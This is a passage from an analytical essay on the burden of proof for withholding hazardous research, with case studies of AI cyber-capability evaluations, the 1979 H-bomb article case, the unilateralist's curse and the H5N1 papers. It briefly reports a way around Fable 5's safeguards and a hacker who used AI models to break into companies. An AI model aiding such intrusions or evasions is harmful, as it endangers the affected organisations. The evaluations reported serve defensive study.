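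After reviewing the oversight of dangerous biology, the German Ethics Council concluded in 2014 that the precautionary principle should mainly govern scientists' responsibility in this area. Edwards (2014) explains in *Taking Stock of Security Concerns Related to Synthetic Biology* that this in effect puts the burden on scientists to show that such research should go ahead and that they are doing it responsibly. The Council wanted a law requiring researchers to report to a central committee before starting certain kinds of work. Most other countries had a patchwork of largely voluntary measures.

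Edwards also points out that there is too little information to assess the risks and benefits of a single experiment convincingly. If he is right, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose. A country would stop a great deal of useful work if it put the burden on scientists, and almost none if it put the burden on their critics.

The burden of proof should probably depend on both the information and the proposed restriction. A method of poisoning with no lawful use can reasonably stay secret until someone gives a good reason to publish it, because very little is lost if the fear of misuse is mistaken. For an ordinary virology paper, the presumption should favour publication. An editor should need much less evidence to hold a paper for three months for specialist review than to suppress it permanently.

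### What happens under a presumption of openness

Scientific journals show what a burden on the critics does in practice. In 2003 a group of 32 editors, most of them American, agreed to modify or reject papers if the potential harm of publication outweighed its potential benefits. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected figures on how often reviewers have found such a danger:

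- **American Society for Microbiology.** In a sample of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to its journals, three received an additional security review, or about one in 5,300.
- **Nature Publishing Group.** Of 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, editors identified 28 as having dual-use potential, or about one in 2,600, and rejected none for that reason.
- **Wellcome Trust.** Between 2009 and early 2014, this large British research funder flagged two grant applications for possible misuse. It turned both down on scientific grounds.

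Reviewers flagged very little research, perhaps because very little biology is dangerous. Rappert found this remarkable, given that the US government had increased its funding for biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001 and much of that money went to the kind of work most likely to raise concern.

The way the reviews worked is part of the explanation. The US government's biosecurity advisory board recognised that almost any result in biology could be misused, so in 2007 it proposed a narrower category for research that one could reasonably expect to be "directly misapplied". The scientists running a project would first decide whether it fell into this category, although many scientific organisations said at the time that scientists knew too little about misuse. Because reviewers had flagged so few cases, the board expected few in future and concluded that the first assessment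 need not take long. A quick assessment by someone with little training will probably not find many more cases.

The counts therefore reflect the presumption as much as the danger. Outsiders can't easily check them because little information is available about what the reviews concluded. An official who distributed much of the American funding reportedly said that no project in recent decades had later been judged a mistake to fund or publish. That is mildly reassuring, but the people looking back probably started from the same presumption as those who approved the work.

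Reversing the presumption would also have drawbacks. If Nature's editors had sent even 1% of those 74,000 submissions for a security review, they would have needed 740 reviews in four years. Specialists in biological weapons would have had to do most of them, and a few months' delay for each paper would have held up a lot of harmless research.

### "We cannot rule it out"

AI developers have sometimes accepted a burden of proof closer to Wingspread's. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It had designed these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic explained that it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer clearly rule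 it out, as it had for earlier models. The protections included tighter security against theft of the model and filters aimed at a narrow range of questions about weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. According to the *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but as a precaution it treated the system as "High" in biological and chemical capability and applied the safeguards for that level.

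The most recent case concerns cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the top level on its scale (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) records that the company classified the model as Critical on 1 September. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later but limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

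Almost no risk can be ruled out completely, so "we cannot rule it out" is a useful standard only if a company says in advance what it wants to rule out and how confident it needs to be. For example, it might want 95% confidence that a model does not double a novice's chance of making a virus.

While models are weak, simple tests are enough to meet such a standard. A chatbot that fails textbook questions about virology is unlikely to guide anyone through growing a virus. Once it passes, the result is ambiguous, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be poor at teaching laboratory work. From roughly that point, the company can no longer rule out the danger but has not yet demonstrated it.

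The next step would be a trial with real people, but such trials are demanding. In the 2025 trial with novices, the interval around the estimate of AI's effect on the core laboratory tasks reached a factor of 2.35, so the trial did not rule out a doubling. By a rough calculation, even if AI made no difference, a trial would need between 200 and 500 people in each group, instead of about 76, to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling. The result would still cover only those tasks and that kind of user.

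A model's ability to carry out cyberattacks is easier to test, because a company can have it attack a simulated network and watch what it does. A few clear successes would show that the danger is real, although even many failures might mean only that the testers had not found the right way to use the model. This ease of testing may partly explain why OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra in 25 days. Nobody can run an equivalent test with a real biological weapon, so doubts about biology may last much longer.

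Anthropic left open the possibility of removing or adjusting the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but this is difficult in practice. By the time a large trial ends, the company will probably have released a more capable model, and evidence that the old model was harmless will not show that the new one is. A precaution adopted because of one uncertain result can therefore carry over from each model to the next without anyone confirming the original suspicion.

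Uncertainty about the probability of misuse can also stop mattering without being resolved. If anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, refusals prevent very little. If companies that sell synthetic DNA screen every order properly, the model's advice may no longer get a novice much closer to a virus. In both cases, restricting the model prevents less harm than before even though its capabilities haven't changed, so a company that reviews only those capabilities would miss the change.

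Meanwhile, whether the standard is reasonable depends mostly on what it triggers. Quite weak evidence can justify a filter that blocks a narrow set of questions about weapons and occasionally inconveniences a biologist. Closing the model to all biologists would be harder to justify, since no company can rule out that this would delay a vaccine. OpenAI came closer to using an option sensibly during its month with Astra, when it paused some work, found out more, and then limited the most dangerous abilities while releasing the rest. But OpenAI did the testing, chose the threshold and decided when the doubt was resolved, while it had a product to sell.

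## Estimates made by interested parties and hard to check

People who estimate the risk of misuse often have a stake in the answer, as OpenAI did with Astra. Those who know a dangerous paper or product best usually made it, want to ban it, or compete with it. The inputs are so uncertain that each side can shift an estimate without lying, by picking defensible figures that suit it.

### Three modest changes

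In one version of the invented epidemic example, withholding the paper would prevent 50 expected deaths but lose 100 lives, so the editor should publish. Suppose an adviser who wants the paper kept secret doubles three inputs: the expected number of attempts, the amount the paper adds to an attacker's chance of success, and the number of people an epidemic would kill.

| | Original figures | Adviser's figures |
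|---|---|---|
| **Expected attempts in ten years** | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| **Chance of success with the paper** | 5% | 7% |
| **Chance of success without it** | 3% | 3% |
| **Share of the period in which restriction works** | One half | One half |
| **Deaths in an epidemic** | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| **Expected deaths prevented by restriction** | 50 | 400 |
| **Lives lost by restriction** | 100 | 100 |
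| **Verdict** | Release | Restrict |

None of the changes looks unreasonable. The historical record is too short to show which rate of attempts is right. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 7% doubles the difference the paper makes, from two percentage points to four, even though it seems like a minor correction. Any two of the three changes would have reversed the verdict.

An adviser who wants to publish can similarly lower the estimate. In the version where withholding the paper would prevent 200 expected deaths, halving the same three inputs reduces that number to 25. This eightfold reduction would not look extreme, because the middle half of the forecasters' estimates of epidemic risk spanned a factor of 200.

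A reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time will find each reasonable. All three lean the same way, but that is weak evidence of bias, because three honest errors would all fall in the same direction a quarter of the time. She would learn more by asking the adviser to repeat the calculation with the lowest figures he could defend.

### Who gains from which estimate

Officials have strong incentives to give high estimates of the probability of misuse. An official will face questions from journalists if an attacker uses a paper she allowed, but probably nobody will ask about a paper she blocked, even if it would have led to a treatment. Her agency can also use a serious threat to argue for more money and wider powers.

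Companies can gain from alarm too. A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors how powerful the product is. If the alarm leads to rules that only large companies can afford to follow, the rules will protect those companies from smaller competitors.

Scientists usually have the opposite incentive. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish, and that funders increasingly expect them to make their data public. When Fouchier calculated that an infected worker would pass on the virus less than once in 33 billion years, he was defending his own laboratory. But authors can also benefit from alarm. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over suppressing a paper rewards people who want notoriety or citations.

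Once a company is ready to sell a product, it has the same reason to call the product safe that an author has to call their work safe. Its incentives can reverse within months, even though the technology has hardly changed.

These motives suggest which way an estimate might be wrong, but not whether it is wrong or by how much. That is hard to find out, as two well-documented disputes show. In one, a government wanted to silence a magazine, and in the other, a company restricted its own product.

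### The hydrogen bomb article

On 27 February 1979, the US Department of Energy received an article from *The Progressive*, with a letter asking the department to check the technical details. "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", by the freelance writer Howard Morland, described how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that a significant part of the article was restricted data under the Atomic Energy Act, and offered to help rewrite that part. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March.

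Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, heard the case. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) explained that the two sides disagreed about how much of the secret was already public. The magazine said any diligent reader could find all of it. The government conceded that some of it was public, but argued that nobody had ever published the article's central ideas together.

Both sides supported their claims with affidavits from distinguished scientists. The physicist Hans Bethe swore for the government that the design was not in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government weapons programmes knew it. One of the magazine's experts, Theodore Postol, had used an article by Bethe as a source.

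Warren sided with Bethe after reading the documents. He rejected a suggestion to appoint a panel of experts because he thought it would only give him more opinions. Still, he remarked that "many wise, intelligent, patriotic individuals can hold diametrically opposite opinions" on the case.

His claims about what the article could do were fairly modest. He said nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists, but the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He also pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to obtain. This is weak evidence, because the need for a large industry could explain the small number of countries just as well.

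Warren then compared the two mistakes he could make and found a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the article, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, with what he believed was the first order of its kind in American history. If he wrongly allowed it, his mistake "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". A later court could correct only the first mistake. He offered both sides a last chance at mediation and, when that failed, barred the magazine from publishing the restricted data until the case ended.

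### What the judge did with probability

Warren compared how bad the results of the two mistakes might be, but not how likely those results were, so his reasoning would apply however small the risk. Wrongly stopping the article would certainly infringe the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it would lead to annihilation only if some country used the article, got a bomb much sooner because of it, and then started a world war that would not otherwise have happened. If each of those steps had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all three would be one in 1,000. If each had a one-in-100 chance, it would be one in a million.

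His decision may still have been right. More than four billion people were alive in 1979, so even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to over 4,000 expected deaths. The loss from censorship was small by comparison, because the government wanted to cut only certain technical passages, and Warren saw no plausible reason why citizens needed them to debate nuclear policy. He also seriously considered whether other countries would get the information anyway, and argued that even a delay could matter a great deal. But he never said, even roughly, how likely the catastrophe was.

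The government had supplied much of the evidence that publication would be dangerous. The Secretaries of State and Defense both told the court that it would increase the spread of hydrogen bombs. Because they served in the same administration, their two statements together were only slightly stronger evidence than one would have been.

Warren's point about irreversibility could justify a short delay, during which a panel of experts might have tested the claim that the information was still secret. But Warren had decided against a panel.

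People outside the court eventually did the testing. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* describes how physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator. One newspaper published that letter, and several others threatened to. The government gave up, an appeals court vacated the order, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979.

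This suggests, but does not prove, that Bethe had overestimated how well the secret was hidden. Argonne is a government laboratory, so its physicists may have known which published sources were correct. Hansen wrote his letter after the lawsuit had drawn attention to the subject and revealed a good deal about it. Warren's published findings were that public sources suggested several possible designs, none of which matched the American one, and that Morland's account was more accurate than any of them. The magazine had asked the government to confirm that its article was accurate, and the government more or less did so by suing. The War Department had seen the danger of such confirmation in 1946, when it avoided telling the Pennsylvania physicists which sentences to cut.

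### Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have twice attracted wide attention by declaring one of their models too dangerous to release. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text, for fear that people would use it to deceive others on a large scale. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Many critics remember this as a false alarm.

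On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous best model on many tests. It gave access only to selected organisations, eventually about 50, that build or protect important software. Under a managed-access programme called Project Glasswing, they would use the model to fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

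Writing on Anthropic's behalf, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company worried more about Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine them into a complete break-in than about its ability to find flaws. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos produced 181 usable attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous flagship model.

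The announcement made Anthropic look both powerful and responsible, so readers had some reason to be wary. There may also have been a less flattering explanation for withholding the model. According to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, the *Financial Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic was holding it back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A company short of capacity might also have a dangerous model, but it would give up very little by withholding a model it couldn't yet serve.

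The best early support for Anthropic came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

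Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, concluded that this independent analysis supported Anthropic's claims about finding vulnerabilities. That slightly overstates the evidence, because the simulation mainly tested whether the model could break into a weak network. The network had no staff trying to stop the attack, and the simulation did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The Institute itself said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

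The strongest challenge came from Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight much cheaper models the relevant code for flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (roughly, pieces of words), recognised a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. Only one fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system.

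Fort had made the task easier by first isolating the right piece of code, whereas Anthropic claimed that Mythos could find such code by itself among thousands of files. Fort acknowledged this difference and wrote that his tests did not show that small models could discover a flaw and build a working attack from start to finish.

A more serious problem emerged when a reader gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code and it still reported a flaw. Fort then tested six models on both versions, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original code every time, but only one recognised the repaired code as safe every time, and three never did.

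A model's warnings are uninformative if it calls code dangerous whether or not it is. Suppose a program has 10,000 sections, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten and half of the sound sections will produce 4,995 false alarms. Fort argued that companies therefore need a good system around the model to separate real flaws from imaginary ones. He may well be right, but AISLE sells such a system.

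Others reached similar results with less help. The Decoder describes a second study in which the firm Vidoc Security gave two public models a freely available coding tool. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that Niels Provos, a security researcher, replicated Mythos-type findings with commercially available models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) quotes Venables, a security executive, as saying that companies without access to Mythos had tried existing models on their own code and "found a ton of vulnerabilities".

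These results are awkward for Anthropic because, if cheap models can find serious flaws, badly protected software is already in danger and withholding Mythos prevents less harm. But they do not show that Mythos was harmless, and Fort himself wrote that the results Anthropic described were real.

In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the blog Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought that Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had said that outside contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports and agreed with the model's severity rating 89% of the time, but not how often the model raised false alarms in its unfiltered output. One of the blog's readers dismissed the danger as marketing and compared it to GPT-2.

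Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, answered part of this complaint. Mythos scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read) and reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. At that rate, the 6,202 reports would contain nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

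The percentages from April and May measure slightly different things, but the later and larger sample is less favorable to Anthropic. It still shows thousands of real flaws, which is hard to explain as publicity. Anthropic did not say how the reviewers had picked their 1,752 reports, and if they started with the most convincing ones, the rest may contain more mistakes. The count also did not show how many of the same flaws a cheaper model would have found with the same effort. Mozilla came closest to making that comparison. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

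### How long the lead lasted

Anthropic never claimed that its lead would last, and by May it had written that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos. OpenAI had already restricted its own GPT-5.4-Cyber by mid-April. The AI Security Institute then judged that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its projection of how fast such abilities were growing, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

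Mythos still outperformed GPT-5.5 on the Institute's own tests. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version completed the company network simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten.

By June, Uren thought it was impossible to keep such abilities from criminals (*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, 2026). He described a hacker with questionable skills who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both older than Mythos. The models had flagged only ten breaches of their rules in more than 1,000 sessions. This is good evidence that ordinary hacking did not require Mythos, but weaker evidence that the Mythos debate was moot, because the open-weight model for which Uren had an independent evaluation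 was still worse than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws.

The sceptics therefore seem right that people could find many serious flaws without Mythos, and Anthropic seems right that Mythos was better at turning flaws into attacks. Whether withholding it did much good depends on how defenders used the time. By 22 May Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A lead of a few months was probably useful, but too short to fix most of what the model had found.

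In June it was the US government that wanted to restrict access and Anthropic that argued the risk was small. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with safeguards for public use, when the government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the same ability was "widely available from other models", including GPT-5.5.

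Fort had said much the same about Mythos in April. Both claims could be true, since a few minor flaws are very different from thousands of unknown ones, and Anthropic had already conceded in May that public models could find many flaws. But in June Anthropic had a commercial reason to stress how common the ability was, which it did not have while it was withholding Mythos.

### When secrecy prevents the check

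The government's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of its concern, and the company said it had received only a spoken account of the problem. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government withdrew the order after nearly three weeks and that neither side described the technical changes behind the reversal. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government overreacted or Anthropic fixed a real weakness.

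*The Progressive* had faced a more extreme version of this problem. When the magazine asked Warren to lift his order, his answer was classified and the editors could not get permission to read it, which made it hard to appeal.

In 2013, a journal withheld the sequence of botulinum toxin H at the discoverers' request. The justification was that existing antidotes failed against the toxin, but the secrecy made this claim hard to check, because few other scientists could test it without the sequence or the bacterium. Lewis and colleagues describe how other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacterium and disputed both the claim about antidotes and the claim that the sequence was so unusual.

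Lewis and colleagues quote a later commentary that called it unethical to hold back competing researchers "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The discoverers may have had no such motive, but the only laboratory holding a sequence has a head start on any antidote, and outsiders cannot tell how much that advantage matters to the laboratory. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible result was a new weapon of terror, not a global catastrophe, so the balance may have favoured at least limited disclosure. The eventual correction required giving samples to people who were free to disagree, but it did not require full publication.

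Beren, a blogger who has worked on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), complained that a colleague who says her idea is too dangerous to share appears both brilliant and responsible, and that nobody can contradict her without seeing the idea. Often, when people eventually told him such an idea, he found that it had been in public papers for years, with very mixed evidence that it worked. They had rarely searched the literature properly, perhaps because checking whether an idea is new seems pointless if you never plan to publish it.

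Beren also worried about the power secrecy gives leaders. A leader who cites secret reasons for a decision is hard to prove wrong in public, and a dishonest one can use the same excuse to keep critics from sharing information with each other. He would therefore keep an idea secret only if it had no use for safety and there was strong evidence that it substantially advances AI, works in large systems, and is not already known in the field.

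His evidence is personal, and he could judge only the ideas that people were willing to show him, which may not have included the dangerous ones. He was also writing about ideas that speed up AI in general, which are a less direct danger than a weapon design. His demand for proof would work badly in biology, where nobody should make a virus just to show that a paper about it is dangerous.

Some people who work on preventing engineered pandemics have similar complaints. Senior specialists disagree about what is too dangerous to discuss, so newcomers struggle to learn the rules and tend to stick to a short list of approved projects. Governments also become suspicious of advice given without reasons. Buying high-quality powered respirators at $500 each for 1% of the world's population would cost about $40 billion, and they would last about five years. A finance minister would want to know what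 kind of disease could justify that expense, but the specialists are reluctant to describe one.

### When an interested party is right

The hidden dangers may still be real. Someone who sells smoke alarms benefits from people's fear of fire, but his figures on house fires may still be accurate. His interest only makes his claims weaker evidence.

Suppose we think a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. If its maker would announce a danger 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it is not, the announcement should raise our estimate of the probability of danger only from 50% to 60%. Suppose instead that we have an outside test that is positive for 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A positive result alone would raise our estimate from 50% to 80%. The same reasoning applies to sceptics, since a firm with a rival product would probably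 have said that Mythos was nothing special whether or not it was.

The most useful tests are therefore the ones that could embarrass whoever runs them. A good test of Mythos would give it and several cheaper models the same budget, no hints, and the same large programs with some of the known flaws already repaired. Reviewers would count the real flaws and false alarms in each report without knowing which model wrote it. If Mythos did no better than the cheaper models, Anthropic would have had little reason to withhold it.

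Evidence from people who would lose by inventing it also deserves considerable weight. Mozilla's engineers had no reason to spend weeks repairing flaws that didn't exist. Fort published the result on repaired code even though it weakened his headline claim, and Anthropic disclosed that reviewers had confirmed as serious only 62.4% of the findings it had rated serious. Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free use of Mythos for the project is less persuasive, because free use also attracts customers.

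A claim can sometimes be tested without revealing the secret. Warren could have asked a few physicists with no security clearance to spend a month in a good library and write down how they thought a hydrogen bomb worked. Bethe's affidavit would have been much stronger if none of them had come close, and the government would have had little left to protect if most had succeeded. Biology has fewer such tests, but a laboratory that reports a frightening result can send samples to a competitor under strict conditions and ask it to try to disprove the result.

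An interested party's choice of what to withhold can also be informative. Publishing a model's false-alarm rate would not help criminals the way publishing a working attack would, so danger is no reason to keep the rate secret. Schneier and Lie were right to ask Anthropic for it in April, though the company may not have measured it yet.

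## Who should decide, and by what procedure

Even people with nothing to gain can release too much hazardous information if each of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. At first he decided to tell nobody, but when war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have kept the same secret for the same reason, but their silence achieved nothing once Rotblat had spoken.

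### The unilateralist's curse

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for information to be released too often when any one of several independent judges can release it alone. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, release has a true value, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each judge estimates this value with some random error and releases the information if her estimate is above zero. The judges care only about the common good, and are as likely to overestimate the value as to underestimate it.

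Suppose release is harmful by one standard deviation of the judges' errors, which means roughly that the harm is as large as a typical mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve, a single judge will be hopeful enough to release the information 16% of the time. With five independent judges, it stays secret only if all five avoid that mistake. The chance of this is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or 42%, so somebody releases the information 58% of the time. In general, if each of N judges has a probability p of releasing it wrongly, the chance that at least one does so is

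P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

The average of the five estimates is probably close to the truth, but the most optimistic judge makes the decision. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

Giving every judge a veto produces the opposite error. If release would be beneficial by one standard deviation, a single judge wrongly blocks it 16% of the time, and at least one of five does so 58% of the time. A majority vote makes both errors much less likely.

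| Rule | Harmful information released | Beneficial information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **One judge decides** | 16% | 16% |
| **Any of five can release** | 58% | 0.01% |
| **Any of five can veto** | 0.01% | 58% |
| **Majority of five** | 3% | 3% |

A veto may still be the best rule for a working weapon design, since wrongly releasing it would be far worse than wrongly keeping it secret. For most research, the two mistakes are closer in severity.

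These percentages hold only if the judges make their mistakes independently. If all five rely on the same faulty report, they will tend to be wrong together, and no voting rule will do much better than a single judge. The curse is also weaker when the facts are clear. If the harm were three standard deviations instead of one, the five judges would release the information less than 1% of the time. But forecasts of epidemic risk can differ by a factor of 200, so judges' errors about a disputed paper are probably large compared with its true value.

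### What a lone judge should do

When several people can each release or block information alone, one person's misjudgment is enough, so the information is released or blocked more often than it should be. Bostrom and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse". They propose a "principle of conformity", under which each person should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the curse if everyone did the same.

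The judges can start by sharing their evidence. This may settle the disagreement, but it can also spread the hazardous information, and well-informed people may still disagree.

A judge who cannot talk to the others can ask what the information would be worth if her estimate were the most optimistic. In one version of the model, she should release it only if her estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero when there are two judges, and at least one standard deviation above zero when there are four. With four judges, this threshold would reduce the chance that someone releases the harmful information from 50% to 9%, and raise the chance that nobody releases the beneficial information from almost zero to 6%. That is a good tradeoff, but she has to know roughly how many other people could release the information, and a scientist with an unpublished discovery often has no idea.

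A researcher could also keep her own opinion and let the group decide what to do. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the safety concerns. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Nuclear physicists had tried something similar in 1939, but the attempt failed because of a single refusal.

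Deciding who should vote is harder. A vote among those able to release the information leaves out people who thought the work too dangerous to begin, so it leans towards release. It also leaves out everyone else who would bear the risk. National laws do not solve this for science that crosses borders, because the country most in favour of release can allow it.

The history of leaks provides an objection. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press although most others with access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done harm in the past, an admission that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes. But they suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that a tendency to act alone did them good. They also suggest that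 Ellsberg could have imagined a vote that included the public.

That last reply is weak, because someone who can choose the voters can usually determine the result. A better reply is that Ellsberg's colleagues weren't neutral, since they worked for the government that the papers embarrassed. Defying a majority is easier to justify if the majority has an interest in secrecy, whereas virologists deciding about a virology paper mostly have an interest in openness.

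Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on for testing even if she is probably too optimistic, because later trials will check for side effects. The curse matters most where no such check follows, particularly with new technologies, weak regulation and rare catastrophes. One of his examples is research that makes influenza viruses more dangerous. He says the researchers defended it with internal reviews and reviewers who shared their priorities, methods not designed for very unlikely disasters.

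### The bird flu papers

The best-documented attempt to decide as a group concerned two 2011 studies in which researchers made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier had submitted his study to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted his to *Nature*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person.

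The papers went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government. Epstein (2025) explains in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the board had no legal power to stop or change a publication. In December 2011 it voted unanimously that the journals should publish the papers only if the details needed to repeat the experiments were removed. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the main reason was that the board thought the benefits for science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. Governments would still have learned from the redacted papers that H5N1 could evolve to spread between mammals, which had been uncertain until then.

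Fouchier had contributed to the alarm. He told an influenza conference that the result was "very bad news", and the press repeated his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes both remarks. By February 2012, according to the medical news site MDedge, he was saying that the virus spread less easily and caused milder disease than early press reports had suggested. Both descriptions may have been sincere, although each may also have suited him at the time, and neither was a substitute for examining the data.

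At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva that month, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then asked the board to reconsider. On 29 and 30 March its members read revised manuscripts, questioned Fouchier and Kawaoka, reviewed new unpublished data on the virus in the wild, and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

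The twelve NSABB members in the majority and the six in the minority read the same manuscript of Fouchier's paper but disagreed about what it showed. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought they did, and that the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term.

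They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority thought that knowing the mutations could help officials recognise dangerous strains in birds, pigs and people, and choose strains for vaccines. The minority replied that the virus might evolve differently in nature, so officials could end up watching for the wrong mutations. They added that existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly contagious strain before it spread. The majority also favoured publishing because countries where the virus was circulating might stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be keeping useful health information from them.

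The 12–6 vote for publishing Fouchier's paper is weaker evidence that publishing was right than it seems. If 18 members each had an independent 16% chance of wrongly favouring release, at least 12 of them would do so only about twice in a million votes. But these members did not judge independently. They heard the same presentations and largely changed their minds together, having voted unanimously the other way three months earlier. Asking them to write down their estimates before any discussion would have helped a little, and a second panel with its own advisers would probably have helped more.

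### Why vetted sharing failed

The first recommendation depended on a system for giving the redacted details to people who needed them. *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle to redact the papers if the US government created such a system (Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*). Someone would have had to decide which scientists in which countries qualified, vet them, and enforce the conditions of access abroad.

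Nobody set up a way to share the details privately. According to CIDRAP, participants in the Geneva meeting opposed redaction mainly because legal complexities made it too difficult to set up private sharing quickly. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism and "no agency was willing to take it on".

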